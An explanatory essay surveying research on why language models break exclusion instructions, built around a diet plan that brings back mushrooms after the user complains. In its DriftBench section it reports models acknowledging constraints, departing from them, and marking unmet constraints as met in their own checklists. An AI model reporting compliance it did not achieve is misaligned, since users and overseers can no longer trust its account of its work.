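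In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) tested whether a forbidden concept is still detectable inside the model. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and repeated part of the study on two other small models. For each of 17 concepts, they compared prompts that didn't mention it, prompts that asked for it and prompts that prohibited it. A simple classifier, known as a probe, estimated from the model's internal state whether the concept was present.

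Halfway through Llama's layers, the average probe score was 0.26 when the concept was absent from the prompt, 0.83 when the prompt prohibited it and 0.90 when the prompt asked for it. In most other layers too, a prohibited concept was a little harder to detect than a requested one, but much easier to detect than one the prompt didn't mention. Ramnauth and Scassellati report no strong white bear effect, in which a ban would make a concept more prominent than a request for it.

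A probe can detect a concept in a model even when the model is unlikely to write the word. A model has to represent mushrooms in some form to recognise which dishes break the exclusion, so the probe score for mushrooms could be high even if the menu contained none. Prohibiting a description of the concept, such as a large white mammal living in the Arctic, also made the concept easier to detect than leaving it out of the prompt, so the effect can't come only from the name.

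The researchers also looked for traces of the forbidden concepts in the models' answers. In their example, a kitchen described without knives might still contain cutting boards and chopping. The effect they measured was very small. Answers averaged 0.284 on a scale of similarity to the concept when it was banned, and 0.275 when the prompt didn't mention it. Answers written under an unrelated ban, such as "Do not mention flowers", scored 0.299. Since an unrelated ban raised the score more than a ban on the concept itself, the small increase is probably not a trace of the forbidden concept.

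The paper reports that explicit mentions fell to zero under a ban, but the researchers excluded answers that broke the ban from this part of the analysis. They report 375 answers with the ban and 408 without it. If all 33 missing answers named the concept, the violation rate was about 8%, close to the 10% of answers that mentioned the concept when the prompt didn't mention it.

The two papers' findings are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Mann and colleagues tracked the probability of a word as the ban became more distant, while Ramnauth and Scassellati compared internal states under a ban, a request and no mention at all. Both sets of results are consistent with a ban leaving a trace of the concept in the model. Neither shows that forbidding a food makes it more likely to appear than not mentioning it.

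### Twenty-one chances to fail

Small risks per meal add up over a diet plan, as in the earlier example of 21 independent meals. If the risk of mushrooms is 5% per meal instead of 1%, the chance that all 21 are free of them falls from 81% to 34% (0.95 to the 21st power). The user would probably say this model can't follow a simple request, even though it leaves mushrooms out of 95% of meals.

The 5% rate and the independence of the meals are both assumptions. The rate is similar to Rana's result for words under low pressure, but that result comes from one-word answers rather than meals, and current models may do much better. For 95% of weekly plans to contain no mushrooms, the risk per meal would have to be about 0.24%, or one meal in 400.

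Meals in a real plan are unlikely to be independent, because Monday's menu is in the model's context when it writes Thursday's. If every plan had mushrooms in all of its meals or in none, the same 5% risk per meal would mean that only 5% of plans contained mushrooms. The calculation also leaves out any influence of the first plan on the second.

The risotto can follow the soup even if the apology has no influence. If each plan has a 66% risk of including mushrooms, regardless of what was in the previous plan, two plans in a row would both include them about 43% of the time.

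Sometimes a word seems to appear only because it was banned. In *Is My AI Getting Snarky?*, an undated post on the Law School Admission Council's website, Troy Lowry describes tiring of some expressions ChatGPT often used. In its custom instructions, which should apply to every conversation, he told it never to use the word "akin" and to write "please note" instead of "it's important to note". For months he saw neither "akin" nor "it's important to note".

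Lowry then asked for a plan to replace a piece of customer-management software. ChatGPT broke both of his rules in its opening sentence, which began with "It's important to note" and went on to say, "I won't be using the word 'akin' as per your request." Lowry wondered whether ChatGPT was losing abilities or developing a sense of humour, but one reply isn't enough to establish the cause, and he doesn't say which version he was using. A plan for replacing software has little use for the word "akin", so ChatGPT was presumably unlikely to use it until it began to acknowledge his request.

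## Why the second attempt repeats the first

The first plan stays in the context after the user rejects it, so the mushroom soup is still part of the model's input while it writes the second. This could explain the risotto even if politeness plays no part, because a blunt model would have the same rejected plan in its context.

### The text before the second plan

Suppose the user complained with the words "Thursday's soup has mushrooms in it." By the time the model starts on Monday's meals, the conversation has mentioned mushrooms five times:

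| Text | Mentions | What the text does with mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 1 | Forbids them |
| The first plan | 1 | Serves them on Thursday |
| The user's complaint | 1 | Objects to them |
| The model's acknowledgement | 1 | Admits that the soup contains them |
| The model's promise | 1 | Rules them out again |

Two of the five mentions of mushrooms are in the polite opening of the second reply, and both support the user's request to leave them out. Only the first plan presents mushrooms as something to eat. That plan is also much longer than the rest, since a week of three meals a day probably takes a few hundred words, while the acknowledgement, apology and promise take 31. It also has the same layout as the text the model has to write next, with a day, a meal and a dish on each line.

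### Why a rejected plan still serves as a template

A language model learns by continuing text, so it will probably make the second weekly diet plan in a document resemble the first. This tendency is useful because it lets a user teach a model a new task by putting a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. The first diet plan works like one of these examples. The user has complained about one dish, but the other 20 meals still show what a plan for this user looks like.

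The user probably also wants the model to keep most of the plan. Someone who objects to one soup may be happy with everything else, so the model has to reuse nearly all of the plan while leaving out one ingredient.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how part of a replaced item can survive. A user asked for code based on UMAP, a method for simplifying complex data, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model switched methods but kept a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug. Without its earlier reply in the context, it wrote correct code. The move from soup to risotto looks similar, because the model replaces the dish the user complained about but keeps the mushrooms.

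Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 real conversations for material wrongly carried over from earlier replies. It flagged about 14% of the replies. In the largest group, 39 cases, GPT-5.2 had stuck with the content or style of an earlier reply and missed something in the user's latest message.

The researchers then took 96 of the flagged cases and replaced all the model's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, such as Wikipedia passages. They kept the user's messages and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Claude flagged none of the new replies. The length of the conversation therefore can't explain the original errors, but the drop from 96 to 0 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Claude was looking for material from earlier replies, and a random Wikipedia passage contains little that a model would carry over. Some of the errors would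 probably also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the influence of earlier errors more directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using arithmetic. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group they tested, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

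Sinha and colleagues then edited the conversations so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of earlier errors rose. They call this effect self-conditioning.

Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but their accuracy also fell when it did. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

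Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning, like in-context learning, happens because the model produces a likely continuation of its context. After many wrong totals, another wrong total is likely. Politeness is unlikely to be the cause, since the models gave only numbers and nobody complained.

Reasoning removed the effect in this task. Qwen3 models that worked through each step before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all correct. This may be because they did not refer back to those answers in their reasoning. A model revising a diet plan has to refer back to the first version, so reasoning may protect it less. Huang and colleagues describe a carry-over error by Qwen3-4B, which they class as a reasoning model. When a user asked it to reflect on some code, it wrote another version of the code instead.

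The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could keep a written counter, adding one at a time, where they had failed to keep a running total. It attributes the difference to the lookup and two-digit addition that the total required. Choosing a new dinner that fits the rest of the week is also a harder step than adding one.

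In an anecdote from the blog post *Strange Habits of LLMs* (2026), ChatGPT broke an instruction five times in a single reply about a software bug. Each time, it noted the mistake, tried again and repeated it. The blogger suggests that each failed attempt made the next one more likely, which fits the idea of self-conditioning. But ChatGPT also admitted each mistake, so the anecdote can't show whether the failed attempts or the admissions led it to repeat the error.

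### When a user rejects a proposal

Unlike the arithmetic task, a diet plan contains an item that the user has rejected. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested what happens when rejected content stays in the conversation. They used 414 tasks in mathematics, coding, database queries and tool use (writing commands for other software), and had a simulated user reveal each task piece by piece. In one task, the model has to work out how much a chef pays for four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound.

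Each task had four versions, which differed in what the user did after stating one of the requirements. The last column gives the average accuracy of eight models over all 414 tasks.

| Version | What the user does after mentioning the 4 bags | Correct answer | Accuracy on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Goes on to the weight and price | $300 | 55.4% |
| Neutral | Asks two questions about the number of bags | $300 | 51.0% |
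| Retained | Proposes 2 bags, then rejects the change | $300 | 47.4% |
| Revised | Proposes 2 bags, then accepts the change | $150 | 49.9% |

The Retained version is closest to the mushroom exchange, because the original requirement still applies and the model should ignore the rejected alternative. Proposing and rejecting a change lowered accuracy by 8 points compared with the Original version. About half of that drop also occurred in the Neutral version, where the user proposed nothing.

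Chen and colleagues then looked at new errors in ten models, meaning tasks that a model had solved in the Original version but failed in another. In the Retained version, 446 of 748 new errors (60%) contained the rejected value. In the Revised version, 201 of 649 (31%) contained the value that the user had replaced.

These figures show how often the old or rejected content appeared in a wrong answer, not how often it caused the mistake. The automatic check covered the whole answer, including explanations and code comments, so it would count a reply that mentioned the 2 bags only to dismiss them. In some cases the cause is clear. GPT-5.6-Luna was comparing the earnings of two people who had each completed 20 tasks, one at $0.80 per task and the other at $0.50. The user proposed raising the first rate to $0.90, then said the change didn't work. The model used $0.90 anyway and answered $8 instead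 of $6.

The effect varied a lot between models. Qwen3-8B dropped about 19 points from the Original to the Retained version, while Claude Sonnet 5 dropped only about 3.

In this experiment the user proposed the unwanted item, whereas in the mushroom exchange the model did. The model's own text may still have played a part, because the model replied to each proposal before the user rejected it. But it can't account for the whole effect, because the rejected content lowered accuracy even when the model had written nothing. When the researchers put an entire task into one message, including a proposal and its rejection, accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 91.7% for the same tasks without the proposal.

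### Longer conversations

Models also do worse when a task is spread over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), by Philippe Laban and colleagues, found that performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task when models received the same instructions gradually instead of all at once. Most of the drop came from inconsistency. With the same gradual instructions, a model's best and worst runs differed by about 50 points on average. One of the four causes the researchers identified was that models relied too much on their own earlier, incorrect answers.

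According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop in accuracy had shrunk to 33% when Laban's team later repeated the test on newer models. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks.

The diet request doesn't have this problem, because the user gives the exclusion at the start and the model doesn't have to guess missing information. The more relevant cause is that the model relies on its earlier answers. When Huang and colleagues removed the model's earlier replies from conversations that revealed a maths problem gradually, performance partly recovered.

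In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) measured how well models keep to an instruction over 50 turns. They collected instructions from real conversations, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and had simulated users ask a series of everyday questions. With one instruction, given in the first turn, the average accuracy of 11 models fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% with three instructions given at the start, and by 63% when the users added the instructions one at a time.

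These losses build up over a long conversation, but the mushrooms return in the model's second reply. *SEQUOR* even gives some reason to expect a good second plan. When a user replaced an old instruction with a new one, accuracy went back to about its first-turn level, so models seem to follow recently stated instructions well. A complaint about mushrooms restates the exclusion just before the model writes the new plan. However, Canaverde and colleagues left out instructions about the content of a reply, such as "no mushrooms", and their simulated users never pointed out a mistake.

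A small coding experiment did make models revise a draft. Sato (2026), in *Repair as Representational Work*, wanted to know whether an unrelated request can make a model lose a rule it has already followed, as some programmers had reported. Each conversation had four steps:

1. The user asked for the code of a shopping cart.
2. The user told the model to store all amounts of money as whole numbers of the smallest unit, such as cents, and not to use two other number formats, float and Decimal.
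3. The user asked for a function that lists the three most expensive items.
4. The user asked to see the complete code.

Sato ran this ten times each with Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5. Two records were defective, the model failed to apply the rule at step 2 in one conversation, and two conversations ended without showing the code. In the other 15, the final code still followed the rule. Sato also ran ten conversations in which step 3 asked for a broad reorganisation of the code. The model failed at step 2 in two of these and kept the rule to the end in the other eight. With so few trials, the true rate at which models lose the rule could still be as high as 18% after the unrelated request and 31% after the reorganisation.

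Step 2 is more like the mushroom complaint than the unrelated request is, because the model has to rewrite a draft that is still in its context. The models succeeded at this in 25 of the 28 conversations with intact records, although in at least one of those 25 the first draft already followed the rule. In one of the three failures, ChatGPT used Decimal immediately after the user forbade it, then corrected this at step 3 without being asked.

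So current models can avoid repeating a draft in their context, at least in a short piece of code. The task was easier than the diet plan in one respect, because the user said what to use instead of the forbidden formats. A user who says only "no mushrooms" leaves the model to find a replacement.

### Removing only the apology

To separate the influence of the failed draft from that of politeness, a researcher could keep the first plan and the complaint the same and change only how the second reply begins. With many open models, the researcher can write the opening words of a reply and let the model continue from there. Four versions would be enough:

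| Version | The first plan in the context | How the second reply begins |
|---|---|---|
| A | The plan with mushroom soup | The acknowledgement, apology and promise |
| B | The plan with mushroom soup | The same facts and commitment, stated without any courtesy |
| C | The plan with mushroom soup | Monday's meals, with no introduction |
| D | A placeholder such as "plan provided" | The acknowledgement, apology and promise |

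The researcher would then count how many of the new plans contained mushrooms. If the courteous wording makes mushrooms more likely, A should produce more of these plans than B. If the two extra mentions of mushrooms do, B should produce more than C. If the failed draft does, A should produce more than D. About 200 plans per version would usually be enough to detect a difference between 20% and 10% of plans.

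None of the studies described here has done this. Huang and colleagues came closest when they replaced the model's earlier replies with unrelated text, but this removed both the drafts and any apologies. The replacement also didn't stop GPT-5.2 from apologising in its new answers. In one, it mistook the unrelated text for its own work and wrote that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

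The four versions would test only the effect of polite words during a conversation. To test the effect of training, the researcher could run version C, which contains no apology, on the warm and cold copies of a single model that Ibrahim and colleagues made, so that both copies continued from the same text.

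## Telling non-compliance from inability

Politeness can override an exclusion only if the model was able to follow it. The mushroom risotto alone doesn't show whether it was, because at least four causes could have produced the same bad plan. The model may not have understood the exclusion, or may not have known which foods break it. It may have been unable to meet every demand while writing 21 meals in one pass. Or it may have been able to comply but didn't.

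### Four causes and a test for each

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not understand the exclusion | Ask it to restate the rule and apply it to examples | It omits the rule or misjudges the examples |
| It lacked the food knowledge | Ask it which foods break the rule | It misses the food that appeared in the plan |
| It could not meet all the demands in one pass | Give it the finished plan and ask it to find and replace the offending meals | It repairs the plan, although its complete new plans keep breaking the rule |
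| It could comply and did not | Send the original request many times, each time in a fresh conversation | Nearly all of the new plans follow the rule |

A researcher should ask each question in a separate copy of the conversation. Otherwise the answer becomes part of the context and may change the next plan.

A model can restate a rule by copying it, so judging examples is a better test of whether it understands the rule. If it understands "no mushrooms", it should accept "stroganoff without the mushrooms" and reject mushroom-stuffed peppers. Asking which foods contain mushrooms can expose a different gap, such as not knowing that beef Wellington usually does.

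Resampling takes more than a few attempts. If 20 fresh plans contain no mushrooms, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. If 60 plans contain none, that upper limit falls to about 5%.

Varying the wording also helps. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, started with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of them. The researchers then wrote close variants of each prompt, making ten versions in all, and counted a success only if the model passed all ten. GPT-5's score fell to about 78%, a relative drop of 18.3%.

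Requiring a model to pass all ten versions of a prompt lowers any score, so wording can't explain the whole drop. A model that failed at random 4.1% of the time would pass all ten only 66% of the time. But Dong and colleagues also found that a small model, Qwen3-8B, could pass a prompt asking for "at most 600" words and fail the same prompt when the limit was 610. A single failed request is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

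### What the diet dialogue can settle

The model's acknowledgement suggests that it understood the exclusion, although it took most of the wording from the user's complaint. The names of the two dishes make it very unlikely that the model lacked the necessary food knowledge.

The exchange isn't enough to tell the other two causes apart. The user could test them by pasting the second plan into a new conversation and asking which meals contain mushrooms. A current model would presumably pick out the risotto. The user could then ask it to replace only that meal, and could also send the original request many times, each in a new conversation.

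If the model left mushrooms out of nearly every plan it wrote in a new conversation, it is able to comply. If it included them much more often when revising a rejected plan, that would suggest the cause is something in the longer conversation, such as politeness or the rejected draft.

Suppose instead that only 40 of 100 fresh plans leave out mushrooms, but 95 do after a separate request to replace the meals that contain them. The main difficulty would then be writing the whole plan in one pass. If the separate request hardly helped, the model would probably be unable to follow the exclusion, even if it could restate it accurately.

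### DriftBench and the knows-but-violates rate

Models often restate rules that they then break. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, measured this with DriftBench, a set of 38 briefs for research proposals in 24 fields. Each brief has five to eight hard constraints and a list of banned moves. One brief is for a study of vaccine hesitancy and measles outbreaks in US counties. It excludes counties with fewer than 10,000 residents and bans the use of social media to measure hesitancy.

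Seven models from five providers wrote proposals under four conditions:

- In the single-request condition, the model wrote one proposal.
- In the neutral condition, the user mostly just wrote "Continue." over six turns.
- In the pressure condition, the user spent the six turns asking for a more novel proposal, a stronger design and an extra component.
- In the checkpointed condition, the user applied the same pressure but twice asked the model to reflect on the brief.

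The study produced 2,116 usable runs. Other language models scored the final proposals from 0 to 4, giving a 4 only to those that met every hard constraint.

After each of the first five turns in the longer conversations, Kruthof also asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to restate the brief's objective, constraints and banned moves. The final restatements averaged 97.3% accuracy. Nearly all of the shortfall came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers often hit a length limit. With a higher limit, its accuracy was 100%.

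The knows-but-violates rate is the share of pressure runs in which the model restated at least 80% of the rules correctly and its proposal still scored below 4. The rate depended heavily on which model did the marking:

| Model | Rate with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Rate with GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
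| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate with both judges, but the worst model depended on the judge. Pressure lowered compliance by similar amounts with both judges.

Most of these cases were milder than serving mushroom risotto to someone who asked for no mushrooms, which would be a clear violation and score 2 at best. Opus, as judge, gave 91.1% of them a 3, meaning that the proposal stretched one constraint or handled it ambiguously but clearly broke none. GPT-5.4 gave about two thirds of them a 3. The line between stretching and breaking a constraint is uncertain, however. When Kruthof told a judge to be sceptical, it gave scores below 3 to 87% of the cases it graded.

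Human raters were stricter than the automatic judge. On 486 constraints that both checked, the raters found 27 clear violations and the judge found none. The raters found at least one violation in 15 of 41 pressure runs, compared with 2 of 26 single requests. The judge may have been more lenient because it saw the models' claims to have followed the rules, which the raters did not see.

The models made those claims because Kruthof's system prompt told them to end every answer with a checklist of the constraints. In the two pressure conditions, a judge that checked each constraint separately found 282 cases in which one of the five commercial models had stretched or broken a constraint. In 257 of these, the model acknowledged the constraint in its final message but departed from it without proposing to change it. It openly proposed a change in only two.

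When one of these unmet constraints appeared in the checklist, the models almost always marked it as met (223 of 229 times) and never flagged a problem. They never flagged a problem with the constraints they had met either, so the checklist didn't help distinguish met constraints from unmet ones. Similarly, the promise in the mushroom exchange names the rule correctly but doesn't show whether the plan follows it.

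In one run on the measles brief, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite set the minimum population at 1,000 instead of 10,000. It kept that figure in every checklist and marked the constraint as met. When asked to reproduce the brief after the fifth turn, it correctly wrote 10,000. But two of its earlier restatements had contained the wrong number, so even a correct restatement may not reflect a stable grasp of the rule.

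In DriftBench, models met prohibitions more reliably than any other type of constraint, departing from them in 2.5% of checks, compared with 19.8% for limits on resources such as budgets. These rates are per constraint, so they are lower than the rates for whole proposals. A language model sorted the constraints into types, and nobody checked its sorting.

### From stating a rule to following it

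"Knows" overstates what the restatements measured. The brief was still in the context, so the model only had to copy it, and Kruthof says the question did not test memory. To follow a rule, the model has to apply it to every relevant choice while also meeting the other demands. For example, a person can repeat the instruction "write a page without the letter e" perfectly and still use the letter.

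A correct restatement therefore doesn't show that the model could have followed the rule. Seeing the same model follow it under easier conditions would be better evidence. DriftBench provides some evidence of this kind, because the models also wrote proposals in response to a single request.

With Opus as judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.87 out of 4 on single requests and never scored below 3, so about 87% of its proposals met every constraint. When the user kept asking for improvements, only 25% did. A length limit cut off many of Sonnet's replies in that test, but when Kruthof repeated it without the limit, the figure was still only 34%. By this judge's scores, Sonnet could usually satisfy the briefs but stopped doing so as the requests for improvements continued.

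GPT-5.4 scored the same single-request proposals 3.05 on average, which implies that only about one in seven met every constraint. By that standard, Sonnet usually failed even without pressure. Opus comes from the same company as Sonnet and may have been too lenient, or GPT-5.4 may have been too strict. So even with this comparison, the conclusion about whether Sonnet was able to comply depends on which model is the judge.

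The requests for improvement also made the task harder, because a proposal with more parts gives the model more places to break a rule. The number of turns was not the problem, since in the main set of marks 31.3% of proposals in the neutral condition fell short of full compliance, close to the 33.2% for single requests. Under pressure, 53.2% fell short. Kruthof does not claim to know why, but mentions sycophancy towards the latest request as one possibility. A complaint about mushrooms is a different kind of pressure, since the user is asking the model to keep the original rule.

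Reflecting on the brief lowered Qwen3-235B's failure rate from 55.4% to 36.0%, but Llama 3.3 70B's stayed above 92%. If the models had merely lost track of the brief, reminders would have solved the problem.

A small follow-up with programming tasks shows why the single-request comparison matters. Under pressure, Flash-Lite's knows-but-violates rate was 80% (16 of 20 runs), close to its 76.3% on research proposals. But it also fell short in 19 of 20 single requests, so the pressure can't have caused the programming failures.

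### Why checking can be easier than writing

A model can check a finished diet plan by answering 21 yes-or-no questions about the dishes, without having to choose them or fit them together. It may therefore recognise a fault that it can't reliably avoid when writing a plan.

Even an imperfect check could help a lot. In the earlier example of 21 independent meals, each with a 5% risk of including mushrooms, only 34% of weekly plans contained none. If a check caught 95% of the meals with mushrooms and each replacement had the same 5% risk, that share would rise to about 90%.

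The DriftBench checklists show that a model asked to check its work may not actually do so. The models wrote the checklists at the end of the same reply as the proposal, where a row of "Yes" answers is a likely continuation whether or not the proposal is sound. In the measles run, a separate judge that went through the constraints one by one marked the wrong population figure as a violation, while another judge that gave the whole proposal a single compliance score treated the same figure as ambiguous. Asking about each meal may therefore work better than asking whether the plan is all right.

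Checking a plan isn't always easier than writing one. If a fault depends on an ingredient the model has no information about, the model will also miss the fault when it checks the finished plan.

### Banning commas and common words

Some failures disappear when a model gets a second pass. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked chat models 40 questions, such as how vaccines work, and added simple bans, such as not using commas or the word "the".

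The models mostly followed the bans. Llama 3.1 8B did so in about 94% of its answers, but the answers became much less detailed. When commas were banned, their average length fell from 685 to 297 tokens. Other language models compared answers written with and without the bans, and rated the restricted ones between 14% and 48% less comprehensive, depending on the model and the judge. Answers from the commercial model GPT-4o-mini were rated 31% less comprehensive.

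For ten of the questions and two of the bans, the researchers also let the models answer freely and then rewrite the answer under the ban. This table gives the length of the restricted answers as a share of the unrestricted ones:

| Model | Ban applied from the start | Free answer, then a rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13% | 59% |

In one case, Qwen wrote 402 words about vaccines when no word was banned, 55 when it had to avoid "the" from the start, and 323 when it rewrote the full answer to avoid "the".

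Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that the models could write full answers under a ban but failed to plan them. This is plausible for Llama and Mistral. But the table measures length, not quality, and the rewriting request included an explicit instruction to stay comprehensive, which could account for part of the gain. Qwen also seems to have had real difficulty avoiding commas, since some of its comma-free rewrites contained four words or fewer.

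The mushroom reply failed in the opposite way, giving a full plan that still included mushrooms. The model also had something like a second pass, since the first plan was already in the context, but it wrote a complete new plan instead of editing the old one. A request to change only the meals that contain mushrooms would be closer to the rewriting test.

Base versions of the three open models showed no consistent loss under the bans, and Qwen's answers improved slightly. Training a model to be an assistant can therefore make it worse at handling a restriction. The researchers think this training teaches a narrow set of answer formats, and that a model falls back on a minimal answer when a ban blocks the words those formats need.

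### The dispute over non-rhyming poems

An online argument in 2024 also depended on comparing a base model with an assistant. One participant had asked ChatGPT for a non-rhyming poem every week for about a year and had nearly always received one that rhymed. Complaints didn't help, even when ChatGPT correctly identified which of its words rhymed.

The critic gave the same opening, for a free-verse poem called "PIZZA", to ChatGPT and to davinci-002, a much weaker OpenAI model not trained to follow instructions. The weaker model wrote a bad poem that didn't rhyme, while ChatGPT, using GPT-4, rhymed in most of its poem. The critic argued that ChatGPT's failure couldn't be due to a lack of intelligence, and that RLHF had hidden an ability the model still had. On this theory, the model had a poor grasp of how words sound because it processes text as tokens, so it stuck to familiar rhyming verse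 that raters were unlikely to mark down.

Another participant thought ChatGPT simply wasn't intelligent enough. In this view, it could check whether a poem met the condition but couldn't quite write one that did, and the extra training might have removed its ability to write one. The critic replied that this argument was circular if "unintelligent" just meant failing at the task, and pointed to evidence that such training changes a model only superficially and is easy to undo.

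The pizza poem is a single example, and it doesn't show that the base model could follow an instruction to avoid rhyme. A base model that writes loosely connected lines will seldom rhyme, even without being told not to.

A third set of results is more informative because it came from ChatGPT itself. A participant asked whether a rhyming poem would be a good response to a request for a non-rhyming one. ChatGPT answered no, and it wrote a non-rhyming poem when the participant then asked for one. So it could comply at least some of the time. The critic warned that it took about ten attempts to tell a better prompt from good luck.

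The dispute is now mainly of historical interest. The critic estimated that ChatGPT went from never succeeding to succeeding nearly half the time during 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced those models. The improvement doesn't settle the argument, because later training could have brought out an ability the models already had or taught them a new one.

### Predicting compliance from the internal state

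Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it will break an instruction. In *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained probes on models' internal states, recorded before the models began to answer, to predict whether the answer would follow an instruction such as a ban on certain keywords. Given one answer that would comply and one that would not, the probes ranked the two correctly about 70–90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

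The probes did not work for kinds of instruction they had not been trained on, so they gave no evidence of a general signal for compliance. The signal Heo and colleagues did find depended more on how the prompt was phrased than on how hard the task was, which fits the idea that models sometimes fail at instructions they could follow if the user worded them differently. But pushing the internal state in the direction linked with success improved compliance only a little, and the models they used are now old.

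Later work has produced similar but limited predictions. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) describes an early warning system for several kinds of behaviour, including failures to follow a required format. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicts whether a model will succeed at a task, but less accurately when the model reasons at length. Dong and colleagues found that probes predicted compliance better than the other methods tested, though still not reliably. *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo, 2025) reports that the usual ways of estimating a model's uncertainty perform poorly on subtle mistakes, and that using internal states helps somewhat but remains inadequate in complex cases.

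In the word-ban study, probes applied before the models had written anything explained between 51% and 93% of the variation in answer length. The researchers take this as evidence that the models had already settled on a short answer. But they trained the probes on prompts with and without bans, and the bans shortened the answers, so a probe could have done well partly by detecting whether the prompt contained a ban.

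A probe that accurately predicts failure doesn't show whether the model is unable to comply. It could be detecting that the task is too hard for the model, or that the model is about to give a familiar response when it could give a better one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) argues that larger models can answer factual questions wrongly even when they have the knowledge to answer correctly. To show the same for a diet plan that includes a food the user asked to leave out, a researcher would have to change something other than the task's difficulty and see whether the model then complied.

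Most of these probes also read the model's state before the first word of its reply, which in the mushroom exchange would be before the apology. A researcher could take a second reading just before Monday's meals to see whether the polite opening had changed the predicted outcome.

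## What makes models keep an exclusion

A remedy that works can help show why the mushrooms came back. For example, if a model leaves them out once the rejected plan is gone from its context, that plan is more likely to have been the cause. Training results are harder to interpret, because training can give a model a new ability as well as remove a bad habit.

### Training on a reply and its correction

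Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, trained chat models to avoid whatever topic the system prompt ruled out. Their method, Direct Principle Feedback, had five steps:

1. GPT-4 proposed about 2,500 pairs of similar things, such as Nike and Adidas. One became the forbidden topic and the other the permitted alternative.
2. A second model planned and wrote conversations in which a chatbot ended up mentioning the forbidden topic.
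3. The second model criticised the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it without the forbidden topic.
4. The researchers discarded cases in which the rewritten reply still mentioned the topic.
5. They used direct preference optimisation to train chat models to prefer the rewritten reply to the original.

The method addresses the problem of models being rewarded too little for complying. The two replies differ mainly in whether they keep the exclusion, so the model can't gain much reward by being more charming.

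Before training, the 13-billion-parameter model mentioned the topic in 34% of test replies, whether or not it was told to avoid it. After training, it did so in 15% of replies with the ban and still 34% without it, so it had learned to respond to the instruction. The test topics were new to the model. However, the system prompt always named an alternative, which a user who says only "no mushrooms" doesn't do. The researchers left bans on whole categories, or on several things at once, to future work.

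The untrained models sometimes answered a question about the forbidden topic, then apologised and said they weren't allowed to discuss it. The trained models could apologise and still change the subject as instructed. In one example, the reply apologises for not being an expert in photography and offers advice on still-life painting instead. Castricato and colleagues didn't measure politeness, though.

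### Rewards from a program

Newer methods use a program to check each reply during training. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) added constraints such as word limits and required keywords to ordinary requests. The model wrote several replies to each request and earned a reward for every constraint it met, regardless of how polite the reply was.

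The researchers then tested the models on IFBench, a set of 300 prompts with 58 kinds of constraint that were not in the training data. The released version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, passed 28.9% of the tests, while a version with the new training passed 44.6% (the paper also gives 45.9%). The training helped with unfamiliar constraints, but the model still failed more than half the time. It scored 92.2% on an older test whose constraint types did appear in training.

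*VerIF* (2025) combines a program with a language model that judges content and style. Without the language model's judgements, the score on a broader test fell from 72% to 59%. A diet plan would need a similar combination to catch hidden ingredients. *VerIF* also reports gains on constraint types outside its training data, though the gains were larger on the types the data covered.

Bans make up a small part of some training data. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) counts 8,887 checkable constraints in a sample of about 5,000 prompts. Of these, about 31% require a word or phrase, and 8% forbid one.

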